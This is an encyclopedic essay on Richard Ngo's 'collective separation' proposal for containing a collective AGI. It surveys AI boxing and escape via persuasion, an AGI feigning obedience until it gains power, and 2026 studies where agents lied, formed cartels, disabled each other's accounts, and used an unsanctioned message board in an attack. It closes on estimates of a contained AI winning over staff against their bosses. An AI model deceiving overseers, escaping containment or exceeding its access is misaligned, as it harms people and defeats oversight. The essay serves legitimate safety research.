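# Richard Ngo's "Safer sandboxing via collective separation": containing an AGI by splitting up its members

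## Boxing, and why Ngo looked for a backstop

On 9 September 2020, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo proposed collective separation, a safety measure for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks people can. It applies to a collective AGI, Ngo's term for many individually general AIs that work together much as a group of people does. Operators would give each real-world task to copies of only a few members, cut off from the rest. They would keep the full collective in near-total isolation and use it for abstract problems. Ngo labelled the idea "speculative brainstorming", as he did every technique in *Shaping safer goals*, the sequence of posts that includes it. He meant it as an extra layer of security to supplement more reliable methods, if anyone finds them.

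Ngo's proposal draws on a long and mostly discouraging literature on confining AI systems, and on his own account of how an AGI might come to have motives that nobody chose for it.

### Locking a system up

Boxing, or sandboxing, means limiting the channels through which an AI system can affect the world. A typical box is an isolated computer with a restricted channel for questions and answers. Some researchers prefer the word "containment". *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) divides the task into preventing the AGI from tampering with its surroundings without authorisation and making sure that what its testers observe is genuine. Both are hard when the system understands its situation and can look for ways round the safeguards.

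A system cut off entirely from the world is useless, and every channel that makes it useful is also a possible way out. The philosopher David Chalmers remarked in 2010 that a truly leakproof system, from which no information reaches our world, "is impossible, or at least pointless", and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the remark.

The best-known attempt to live with this difficulty is the oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. It analyses and criticises various ways of controlling such an AI, and finds that even this narrow arrangement presents considerable challenges. Boxing limits an oracle less than it would most systems, because an oracle only has to answer questions. But people act on the answers. If an oracle in a perfect box supplies a design for a drug, somebody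 will make the drug, so an oracle with aims of its own could choose its answers for what people will do with them. As a partial remedy, Bostrom later suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only when all of them agree.

An AI might get the people at the slot to let it out. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge imagined a prisoner shut in a house, with jailers who think a million times more slowly. Vinge thought that, over some years of the prisoner's time, a piece of helpful advice to the jailers would end up setting the prisoner free. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tried a similar scenario as a role-play, in which one person plays the AI and tries to talk another into opening the box. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), the experiment showed that human factors make containment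 difficult. The same paper gives a more hopeful account of proposals by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to narrow the AI's communication channels until even a superintelligent system could not trick an operator into doing something dangerous.

There is also no general test for whether a program is safe to run. Alfonseca and colleagues proved this, and *On Controllability of AI* also covers their proof. They start from a function Harm(R, D) that would decide, for any program R and any input D, whether running R on D will harm people. If Harm existed, someone could take any calculation that is harmless in itself and add a last instruction that does harm. The combined program would harm people exactly when the calculation finishes, so Harm could be used to determine whether an arbitrary program ever halts, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that. This is less damaging to boxing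 than it sounds, because the proof only rules out a procedure that works for every program, and an engineer has to contain a particular program on a particular machine.

That leaves the practical questions of how strong the boxes are, how many are needed, and how burdensome they are. The *Guidelines* present containment as a way for researchers to test and develop AGIs with sturdier safety properties, not as a long-term solution. The earlier containment paper describes the measures then available as apparently too burdensome for competitive AGI projects, but argues that lighter ones could still reduce the risk.

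Ngo accepted that people might keep a few sandboxes highly secure for testing. But a system deployed to do useful work has to run in a great many places at once, and he doubted that anyone could secure all of them against the full intellect of a superintelligent AGI. He therefore proposed putting less of that intellect in each place. The *Guidelines* had already proposed security boundaries inside the box, to keep an AI from disabling its tripwires (alarms that detect misbehaviour) or learning what they are, but Ngo's boundaries separate the parts of the AI itself.

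### Motives that nobody rewarded

A box matters most if the system inside might pursue something its makers do not want. Ngo gives his reasons for expecting this in the other posts of *Shaping safer goals*. The six-post sequence looks for ways to shape agents towards safer thinking and motives through the conditions of their training, without relying on a precise specification of what an AI should do.

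The opening post, *Multi-agent safety* (May 2020), starts from the idea that building an AGI by machine learning requires a curriculum, a sequence of datasets or environments that develops general cognitive skills. Writing one by hand could be very difficult. Ngo pointed out that agents had already done very well at Go and StarCraft without seeming to gain such skills. So researchers will be tempted to automate the curriculum, as they already have for some games. In self-play, a program plays against itself, so its opponent is always about as good as it is. The same thing can happen on a larger scale when many agents share a rich simulated world, because whenever one agent improves, the others face a new problem, whether they are competing or cooperating with it. Joel Leibo and colleagues named this a multi-agent autocurriculum in 2019. Ngo took it seriously as a route to AGI mainly because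 something like it seems to have produced human beings.

Suppose researchers reward the agents for gathering virtual food. To get more of it, the agents might work out theories of their simulated physics, invent ways of communicating, or form coalitions. The researchers care about these skills rather than the food, but the skills are much harder to recognise and reward directly. Ngo therefore expected researchers to pick reward functions that matter little in themselves but lead to sophisticated competition and cooperation. He predicted that the agents' most interesting and intelligent behaviour would be behaviour that the reward function never directly encouraged, and their motives could arise in the same indirect way.

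This makes the usual safety methods hard to apply. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to judge the behaviour of systems more capable than their judges, and they generally assume that an agent has a task it can do well or badly. Ngo argued that it is unclear what good behaviour would mean in a simulated scramble for food, because the scramble doesn't correspond to any task that people want done.

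The system learns real tasks later, in fine-tuning, a short period of extra training that adapts it to a job. Ngo compared the two phases with human evolution and human education. Humans didn't evolve to do accountancy, but their evolved brains let them learn it in a few years. An AGI with general skills should likewise need little extra training. That would leave less real-world training to supervise, but so little training may also do little to change the system.

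Ngo's example is an agent that has learned to amass resources because doing so was rewarded throughout its early training. Its developers then fine-tune it to be a chief executive who does not hoard resources for itself. The agent could discard the old goal, or it could keep the goal and realise that it will get more in the long run by feigning obedience until it has more power. In both cases, it would look to the developers like a good chief executive. Ngo thought the second outcome more likely because it takes only one additional inference, while the first means removing a goal that a very long training period kept reinforcing. He expected the worry to apply most to motives that are useful in almost any situation, such as gathering resources and building coalitions.

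Bostrom's better-known argument is that an agent that already has a goal, almost whatever it is, will seek resources as a means to it. Ngo asks how training gives an agent its goals in the first place, so on his account the agent may end up valuing resource-gathering for its own sake. The shakiest step in his argument is the claim that training will favor whichever change takes the fewest steps of reasoning to describe. Nothing guarantees this, and Ngo supported it with an analogy to the robustness of people's biological drives, without an experiment. He was also unsure how far his argument applied to the models of the day. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, came closest to his picture of long pretraining followed by light adaptation, but he did not know whether it was useful yet to speak of its "motivations".

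In January 2021, in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, Ngo claimed that multi-agent training is among the likeliest ways to build AGI and among the most dangerous, though he added that he did not believe all eight claims as stated. His claim about likelihood has held up only in part, since today's leading systems grew out of language models, which learn first from human text, and multi-agent training has come late. His claim about danger looks better. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that after Anthropic trained its Claude models to resist adversarial agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. Anthropic attributed this to that training together with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared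 once the company left both out for its Opus 4.8 model. So competition can teach a model behaviour its developers did not want. Whether fine-tuning could have removed that behaviour afterwards remains open, because Anthropic dropped the training that caused it and did not test this.

### Attempts to shape the motives

If late training is too weak, the obvious alternative is to intervene earlier. *Multi-agent safety* first suggests putting human instructions into the simulated world during the long early phase, with a large reward for obeying and a large penalty for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, so that following instructions is the only habit that is reliably rewarded. They need not resemble anything people would actually ask for, and Ngo even saw some benefit in instructions that people would hate to see carried out in the real world.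 He took obedience to mean following the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording.

Selection for obedience, which Ngo published a day after collective separation, builds this into the structure of the training. A planner agent receives detailed instructions for a task too complicated for it to do alone. A worker agent shares the planner's reward but cannot see the instructions, and gets only short commands and feedback. By training on many tasks with many planners, and with goals that change midway, the worker should learn to find out what the planner wants and to have no other aim.

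Ngo proposed gradated curricula, which would change the order of training. An agent would start among competitors, where he expected both intelligence and bad motives to develop most easily. It would then move to general tasks on its own, then to limited tasks such as games, and finally to answering questions. The hope is that the agent would keep its intelligence through these moves but lose its aggression, though Ngo was very uncertain that it would lose the aggression.

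A commenter on *Multi-agent safety* used the chief-executive example to argue against the obedience proposal. Agents may pick up simple motives, such as self-preservation, before they encounter human instructions. They could then learn that following instructions helps them survive, without ever coming to value following instructions. This also takes only one additional inference. Another commenter made the same point, arguing that if we select for agents that obey because they know disobedience will kill them, they will no longer have that fear once they leave the simulation.

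Ngo replied that timing might make a large difference. He compared fine-tuning an agent as a chief executive to starting a new task 99% of the way through its training, whereas teaching it to follow instructions could start at 20%. He added that instructions can push directly against the agent's first motives, which is much harder to arrange in the executive's job. He agreed that the concern remained. His point about timing has some force, since the agent's first motives would have had less time to become fixed. His second point is weaker, because a resource-loving agent will also obey an order to give up resources if disobeying carries a heavy penalty and it expects to gain more by obeying. Its obedience therefore does not distinguish the two kinds of agent.

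Ngo also worried that agents trained in simulation might learn to obey other artificial agents instead of people. Something close to this may have happened since. AI companies now train models as subagents, which carry out work under another model's direction, an arrangement similar to Ngo's planner and worker. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes such training played an important part in making its agents defer to one another, including in their 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

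All of these schemes depend on the agent acquiring the right motives and keeping them outside the simulation. Ngo thought that any competitive safety proposal would probably have to rely on this kind of generalisation. Collective separation instead limits how much capability a system can use in any one place. It can be added to an AGI however it was trained, and it matters most when the attempt to shape the AGI's motives has failed without anyone noticing. The executive that was only pretending to be obedient would still want its resources, but it would have to pursue them without the rest of the collective.

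## What a collective AGI is, and how it differs from a single system and from AI services

Collective separation only makes sense for an AGI whose parts still work when separated. Ngo described such a system in *AGIs as collectives*, published on 22 May 2020, about three and a half months before the separation proposal. He first called it a population AGI, then renamed it a collective AGI to match the usage of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "collective superintelligence" that owes its ability to many lesser minds working together.

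Ngo's model for a collective AGI is humanity. No single person was clever enough to take over the world and gain power over chimpanzees, but millions of people passed on and improved what they knew, until the group was far more capable than any of its members.

Developers might create a collective by training many agents together, which Ngo already thought likely, or by training one AGI alone and copying it to get more work done. If the work is research, letting the copies share their findings also helps. Copies that had never trained together would have to learn to cooperate, and Ngo later argued in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* that their general intelligence should let them do so. Large groups of agents already do important work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) notes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came from many agents working together.

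### Modules, services and members

Other systems have many parts too. Ngo distinguished the collective from a single AGI made of modules, and from Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), Eric Drexler's model in which many specialised AI systems jointly cover the tasks people want done. The differences are these:

| | Single AGI made of modules | AI services (CAIS) | Collective AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One objective shapes all the modules together | Developers build each service for its own task | Training shapes each member separately, and members cooperate because it pays them to |
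| Likeness | Modules differ by function | Services differ by task | Members are fairly alike and may start as identical copies |
| Generality | No module is general alone | No service is general alone | Every member is general and can fill several roles |
| Goals | Modules have no large-scale goals of their own | Services have bounded tasks | Any member may have goals of any scale |

Generality matters most for separation, because a module removed from a single AGI would probably do nothing useful, whereas a member of a collective can do a job by itself. The last row is less reassuring, because a member with large-scale goals still has them when it works alone.

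Donald Hobson, commenting on the post, doubted that the boundary between one AI and many "carves reality at the joints". His example was iterated distillation and amplification, a training scheme in which a model repeatedly learns to imitate a person who is using the model as an assistant. The result is one neural network, but if every round of imitation were perfect, it would do the work of exponentially many people. Hobson also pointed out that AIs can be similar to different degrees. Two might be bit-for-bit identical, share a network but have different memories, or have entirely different designs.

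He suggested two ways to clarify the idea. One is to count AIs as separate if their final goals differ, so that one might randomise its actions to stop another from predicting it. The other is to imagine cutting every cable between two sets of computers and ask whether both sides would still act purposefully. The cable test is the useful one here because Ngo's proposal amounts to cutting the cables. If both sides would keep working, operators can separate them, whether or not they were "really" one system before.

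### Drexler's services and Ngo's dilemma

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI in terms of the services it performs, rather than as a single powerful agent. Drexler's example of a service is translation, a task that ends once the system has produced the translated text. A translation system could draw on superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but if its developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will apply that knowledge only to translating and has no reason to make plans about the future of the world.

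In this model, general ability comes from the service of developing new services. Drexler reasons that AI will let people gradually automate and speed up human tasks, including those that make up AI research, and that this will speed up the supply of new services. No individual system has to rewrite itself. The services may include agents, but the model does not depend on them. Because developers build a service in one place and customers use it in another, the service can stay fixed while people test it thoroughly.

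Ngo (2019) wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* after several conversations with Drexler. He was broadly sympathetic to the idea that AI services would take over most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he objected that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

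Most of Ngo's reasons concern the difficulty of combining weak services. Many complex tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the essay. People also use the same faculties for most of what they do, so merging services that need similar faculties would be more efficient, and the merged system would start to look like an AGI. The services would also need an overseer with broad knowledge and long-term plans, and if it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case their disagreement was about how well such a job can be divided.

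The agent teams that researchers tested in 2026 look more like Ngo's picture than Drexler's. Their designers typically took one general model and gave each copy a role in its instructions, rather than training a narrow system for each role. However, the copies often receive small, bounded jobs, as in Drexler's picture.

Collective separation seems to face a version of the same dilemma, though this is an inference from comparing the two proposals, and Ngo might reject it. Separation avoids the problem of building general ability out of narrow parts, because every member is general from the start. But operators still have to decide how many members to put on a task. A large subset may be too capable to contain, and a small one may lose to a competitor who uses a whole collective. Operators have some flexibility, since they can change the size of a subset without retraining anything and save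 the full collective for problems that need it. But they are worse off than users of Drexler's services in one respect. A translation service, if it is safe, is safe because it only translates, whereas a small subset has fewer means of doing harm but may still have harmful goals.

### Comparing a collective with an equally capable single AGI

*AGIs as collectives* also compares how dangerous a collective AGI and a single AGI would be. To keep the comparison fair, Ngo imagined a single AGI that could do as much scientific research and other high-level work as the whole collective.

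Ngo hoped that a collective would be easier to interpret than a single AGI, because its members have to pass information to one another in some standard language, whereas the modules of a single AGI may develop private ways of communicating. People could also limit how much the members send. Hobson replied that a tight limit helps an observer by pushing the members to send what matters most, but also pushes them to compress their messages. Perfectly compressed data looks like noise to anyone who can't decompress it.

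Messages in plain English can each be harmless but together lead an agent to break a rule. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, studied such cases in 1,670 constructed conversations, in which the agent broke the rule 93% of the time. Deleting the single most necessary message reduced this to 45%, and deleting groups of messages chosen by Chidichimo's method reduced it to 6%. The difference was largest where any one of three messages was enough to cause the violation. Deleting one of them left the rate at 99%, because the other two remained. These results support part of Ngo's hope, since investigators could find the cause by deleting messages and running the agent again. But a reviewer who judges messages one at a time would miss much of their combined effect.

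A collective would also be more flexible than a single AGI. A group's norms, such as the rules of a debate, help it solve problems, and a collective could redesign its own norms. Ngo thought the parts of a single AGI would fit together more rigidly but also more efficiently, which is why he also expected one person with a double-sized brain to be far cleverer than two ordinary people working together. Hobson objected that many of the obstacles to modifying human brains do not apply to AIs. It is doubtful that flexibility makes a collective safer, because a collective that can reorganise itself can also improve itself without anyone's help.

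A single AGI is easier to retrain than a collective. Its developers can train it on a new objective the same way they trained it on the old one. With a collective, they have to work out which members deserve credit for a joint result. Ngo cited work by Sunehag and colleagues (2017) on how this can go wrong. When one agent starts to learn a new skill, it can disrupt the others and lower the reward, so the agent learns to stop trying. Anderson warns that rewarding members for their individual contributions could encourage them to claim credit deceptively, or to hide their work so that others cannot take credit for it.

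Ngo thought a collective would probably have less agency than an equally intelligent single AGI, meaning it would pursue goals less strongly, because its members may pursue different goals. But competition among the members could push the group towards dangerous behaviour, as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) gives some support to this worry. In its simulated trading, a classifier labelled 12.6% of the agents' emails as misaligned, and these emails appeared in all 20 runs although nobody had prompted the agents to send them. Receiving one multiplied an agent's odds of sending a misaligned reply by 1.65, and running low on stock raised the odds by a similar amount. However, these agents were trading for separate owners, so the result applies more directly to a market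 of AIs than to a team with a common task.

Ngo concluded that the danger depends mainly on how developers train the members. If both kinds of system were trained the same way, he did not know which to prefer, and he asked for more arguments on either side.

### What "safer" means

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to debates about AI risk, asked whether by "safer" Ngo meant that a system makes immediate catastrophe less likely, or that it makes a good long-term outcome, a "success story", more likely. Ngo answered that the main arguments for AGI being dangerous rely on certain properties, including agency, unbounded goals and the ability to improve itself, so they apply less to a system that has less of these properties. He acknowledged that danger might not rise steadily with these properties, or that reducing them might not help until they fall below some threshold. He set both objections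 aside because the properties were still too vague to tell whether either was right.

Wei Dai thought there were many separate ways for AGI to go wrong. He argued that most designs are unsafe and that perhaps only a few are both safe and feasible. Since some of those few might be highly agentic, he did not think that making an AGI less agentic would in itself make it safer. Ngo replied that most of the arguments for these separate dangers had received too little scrutiny to deserve much weight, and that anyone who proposes a way for the world to end has the burden of proof. Wei Dai thought the claim that AGI could end the world was less bold than Ngo suggested, because superhuman AI would be more powerful than anything the world has seen, and the damage civilisation can do to itself has tended to grow with its power.

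Ngo and Wei Dai did not settle this disagreement, which affects how much collective separation is worth. Separation reduces what a badly motivated system can do in one place. If Ngo is right, that is a gain even if nothing else changes, but if Wei Dai is right, its value depends on what people do with the time and work they get out of the system. Ngo accepted at least part of Wei Dai's point, since he said he would try to connect his next post, on separation, to a success story.

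### Whether aligned members make an aligned group

Ngo later wrote in *Eight claims* that he had seen little compelling explanation of why interactions among many aligned AIs might be catastrophic, but in the comments on that post he allowed that someone might trust one system and still be unsure about 1,000 copies of it working together. He sounded more confident in a March 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. There he said that if the first AGI is aligned, a collection of its copies will be too, and otherwise it won't be. He advised solving alignment for a single agent first.

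Safe members do not guarantee a safe group. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) gives a simple example. One kind of agent only sends a number. Another runs a dangerous program if it receives its own secret number, and otherwise stops. Each is harmless alone, and a pair is dangerous only when the numbers match. A list of approved agents cannot fix this. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four belong on the list, but the list then also permits the dangerous pair of sender 1 and receiver 1.

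The example shows that testing agents individually can miss a danger. It does not refute Ngo, because a receiver that will run a dangerous program on cue is hardly aligned in his sense. It also doesn't show how often groups of well-trained models go wrong, which would take experiments to find out.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on ten consulting assignments and two software projects, all of which set business aims against ethical ones. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business aims and worse on ethics. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. They also refused more often, but still scored 2.27 points higher when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical. In the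 transcripts, agents with narrow jobs often ignored the ethics of the whole project, and some stopped emailing colleagues who objected, which may explain the gap. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared on the consulting tasks and one software task, but persisted on the other. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. Their teams had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but the researchers had made sure it could not do both. They scored safety as the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

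Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weakest models. But better models did not make worse teams on every task. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

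The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Controlling for these three behaviours removed about 84% of the gap. The explanation fit the news task less well. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. These results all come from Claude models on tasks built to force a trade-off, so the size of the gap elsewhere is unknown.

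Groups can also work badly. Paliskara and colleagues compared one agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent, across 77 scenarios. When researchers' agents had to share a computing budget, teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent. Larger teams had more idle members. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The failures were often easy to fix. In a simulated clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from about 70% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

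Members that are alike can fail to divide work well among themselves. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had agents choose between two servers. In one test, nine jobs remained, and the larger server had room for six and the smaller for two. When agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 learned that the larger server had recovered, all nine chose it in all 24 groups, leaving the smaller one idle. In models from two other companies, agents spread out better when each received a different number, even without instructions for using it. Likeness could also cause worse harm than wasted server time. Anderson argues that if a situation leads one copy of a model to misbehave, other copies are likely to follow.

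Ngo's claim that copies of an aligned AGI will be aligned together therefore looks too strong, at least for today's models, though the fixes that worked were fairly simple. He also claims that copies of a misaligned AGI will be misaligned too. Collective separation is meant for that case, which these experiments did not test. They do suggest a drawback to dividing a system up. The single agent in the sepsis task did better partly because it saw the whole job and had no other agent to leave the problem to. A small subset with a complete task might keep that advantage, but it could be lost if operators split the task among several subsets and kept each one ignorant of the rest.

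## Giving each task only part of the collective

Ngo's case for separation has four premises:

1. The tasks that need the most intelligence need the least contact with the world.
2. Operators can lower a collective's capability without retraining it, by using fewer members and limiting communication among them. This is hard to do with a single network.
3. A small subset does tasks in the world nearly as well as the whole collective would.
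4. People can contain one member, even if it is as intelligent as a hundred people, provided it could not communicate with the rest beforehand.

Ngo's example is an AGI that works on the world's energy supply, with each successive stage using fewer members and giving them more access to the world. The whole collective first derives the physics of more efficient power sources in near-total isolation. Operators then copy members that know the subject, and separate subsets of these copies design power plants. These subsets test prototypes and judge whether a plant is practical to build, so they have closer contact with people. Even smaller subsets oversee the plants' daily operation and must be free to act on their own in real time.

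Ngo expected too little data to fine-tune the designers, who would have to rely on their general intelligence, as human engineers do. Running a plant might be a job defined clearly enough to provide training data, and he thought small subsets of the collective would be easier to fine-tune.

### Whether the hardest tasks need the least access

Ngo thought an AGI could discover scientific theories or make major strategic decisions in a sandbox that allows only brief text outputs. A personal assistant or web administrator may often need internet access, but superhuman ability would help much less with that work.

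Mathematics suits this approach well. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI says it kept them isolated and monitored. Only a proof had to leave the sandbox, and a computer could check it.

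Hard problems differ in how much knowledge of the world they require. A commenter on the LessWrong post *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* pointed out that an AGI can do theoretical mathematics without knowing anything about the world, but needs a lot of physics, chemistry and biology to cure cancer, and needs to know how human society works to win a war or an election. In a contest, whoever has the most complete and current data will probably win. Someone replied that cancer research is still much safer than wars or elections.

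Ngo's example of strategic decisions is open to the objection that a military adviser can answer in a few lines of text but needs constant news from the front, and people will act on what it writes. The energy example has a similar problem, because designing a plant takes prototypes and contact with people as well as a lot of intelligence. An accident at a working plant might call for hard thinking and immediate action together, and the few members on duty could not wait for the full collective. Ngo's premise is strongest for mathematics and theoretical science, and weakest where people are competing.

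### Lowering capability by removing members

Operators can leave most of a collective's members out of a task, whereas they can't just remove parts of an ordinary neural network without retraining it. They could limit the network's thinking time or memory, but Ngo expected this to hurt its work on easy tasks too, since even those can require detailed calculations and long-term memory.

It has since become easier to reduce a single model's abilities. Today's reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and developers can cap the length of that text. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested four models on questions that require linking several facts. Single agents averaged 29% accuracy with 100 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning and 39% with 500. Ngo's objection may still apply, because a low cap would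 also leave a plant operator less room to reason through routine calculations.

The safety gained by leaving members out of a task depends on how much members gain from working together. If they gain little, separation barely reduces their usefulness but also provides little protection. If they gain a lot on every task, small subsets will do poor work. Separation works best if coordination helps a lot with abstract research and attempts to cause harm, but little with ordinary work in the world.

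Many published comparisons exaggerate the benefit of teams because the team uses far more computing than the single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies to correct for this. A fairer comparison is with one model that answers the same question several times independently and takes a majority vote. In comparisons of this kind, or with matched computing budgets, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average. In results from Choi and colleagues (2025), a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, five debating agents 71.5%, and a majority vote among five independent answers 74.7%. The debaters seem to have gained accuracy from having five answers and lost some of it by discussing them.

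Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason. A team produces its messages M from the same material C that a single agent sees, so the messages cannot contain more information about the correct answer Y than C does. Formally, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. A single agent that used C perfectly would therefore do at least as well as a team that relied on the messages. Real models lose track of long or noisy material, which could let teams catch up. In the tests, with equal thinking budgets, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest.

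The argument changes if members know different things. In an example from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, three members each hold one random bit and must work out whether the number of ones is odd. All three together can do this, but any two can only guess. If a dangerous ability were spread out like this, removing one member would remove all of it. But operators could not use a subset's size alone to estimate what it can do.

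Communication also helps on long problems where agents can measure their progress. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents a shared folder and 25 unfamiliar games without instructions. Teams of five finished a game in 8.0% of trials, compared with 2.2% for the best of five agents working alone. Matching the teams took 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as many tokens. All 64 agents that tried one of the games alone failed, but teams of five solved it 65% of the time. On a set of command-line tasks, two communicating agents did no better than two separate attempts. Teams also did worse than independent agents on the games until each agent had done a fair amount of work.

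That is roughly the pattern Ngo needs. The search for software vulnerabilities matters more for safety, but it fits the pattern less well. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The group found 266, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used 27 million tokens to their 6.5 million, and about half its finds were outside the code that the separate agents had to search. Within the same code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability. The forum may have helped the group choose where to look, but operators who wanted to limit agents' ability to find vulnerabilities would probably achieve more by cutting the number of agents than by cutting their communication.

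Communication mattered more in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Anderson reports that agents in that attack used exploits other agents had shared on a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the board as unsanctioned, so operators cannot assume that agents are separate just because nobody gave them permission to talk.

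It is unclear how much coordination contributed to the Navier–Stokes result, because OpenAI reports no comparison with the same agents working alone. People also shifted agents between problems and used another AI system to pass the best ideas from group to group. But nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about the Euler equations in about 50 hours. So a group a hundredth of the size could still produce a major result, and a subset that is small compared with the collective may be very capable.

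### How well a few members do the work

Ngo's key claim is that a small subset would manage one power plant nearly as well as the whole collective, and much more safely. Some of the best evidence for the first half of this claim comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared single agents and teams in 260 configurations with equal computing. Teams helped most on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and beat a single agent there by up to 80.8%. On a planning task whose steps depend on one another, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to struggle with work that uses many software tools, and to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. These patterns are loose, since the statistical model behind them explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

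Running a plant probably resembles the planning and tool-heavy work more than the financial analysis, which supports Ngo's proposal. But the title of the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), suggests a problem for separation. If members become so capable that working together adds little, a small subset will do its job well but may also be nearly as dangerous as the whole collective.

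In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in software engineering. They asked agents to rebuild programs that the agents could run but not read. A lead agent gave out the work, and each worker saw only its own part. Teams beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much. Using more than four workers to write or test code brought no further benefit, and neither did letting agents message one another. Extra planners continued to help, because they could explore different parts of the program's behaviour at once. So a small subset of the collective might be enough to build something to a known plan, but a larger one may be better for finding out how something unfamiliar works.

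A group can also do worse than one well-informed member. Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents, so that the facts they all had pointed to the wrong choice. Groups running on its Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. For plant management, this suggests giving one member everything it needs to know about the plant.

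Research on the live web is harder to reconcile with Ngo's claim. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites a team of Claude agents that outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test, though the team used 3.75 times as many tokens. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4 as a swarm and 60.6 as a single agent on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. Kim and colleagues found that teams gained only 9.2% on web browsing when given the same amount of computing as a single agent. Much of the benefit may therefore come from extra computing, but customers who want the best answer will still pay for a team.

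Separated subsets can come into conflict when they encounter each other. Anthropic told three agents to translate the same program into three different languages, without telling them about one another. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts to kill competing processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Subsets that run neighbouring plants would need some way to learn about each other, which would make them less separate.

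### Containing a very intelligent member

Ngo believed that with enough effort people could design deployment and monitoring protocols that a single member could not break. One commenter on his post was less confident. The commenter imagined a dream team of a hundred people, among them scientists, political strategists and public speakers, all working smoothly towards the same goal. Now suppose that a single AI is more capable than this team, and that people keep it apart from others like it and ask it to design and build a power plant. The commenter gave these estimates of what might happen:

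| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| The AI builds a rapport with the people it works with | 98% |
| It convinces several of them that it is more benevolent and trustworthy than their bosses | 90% |
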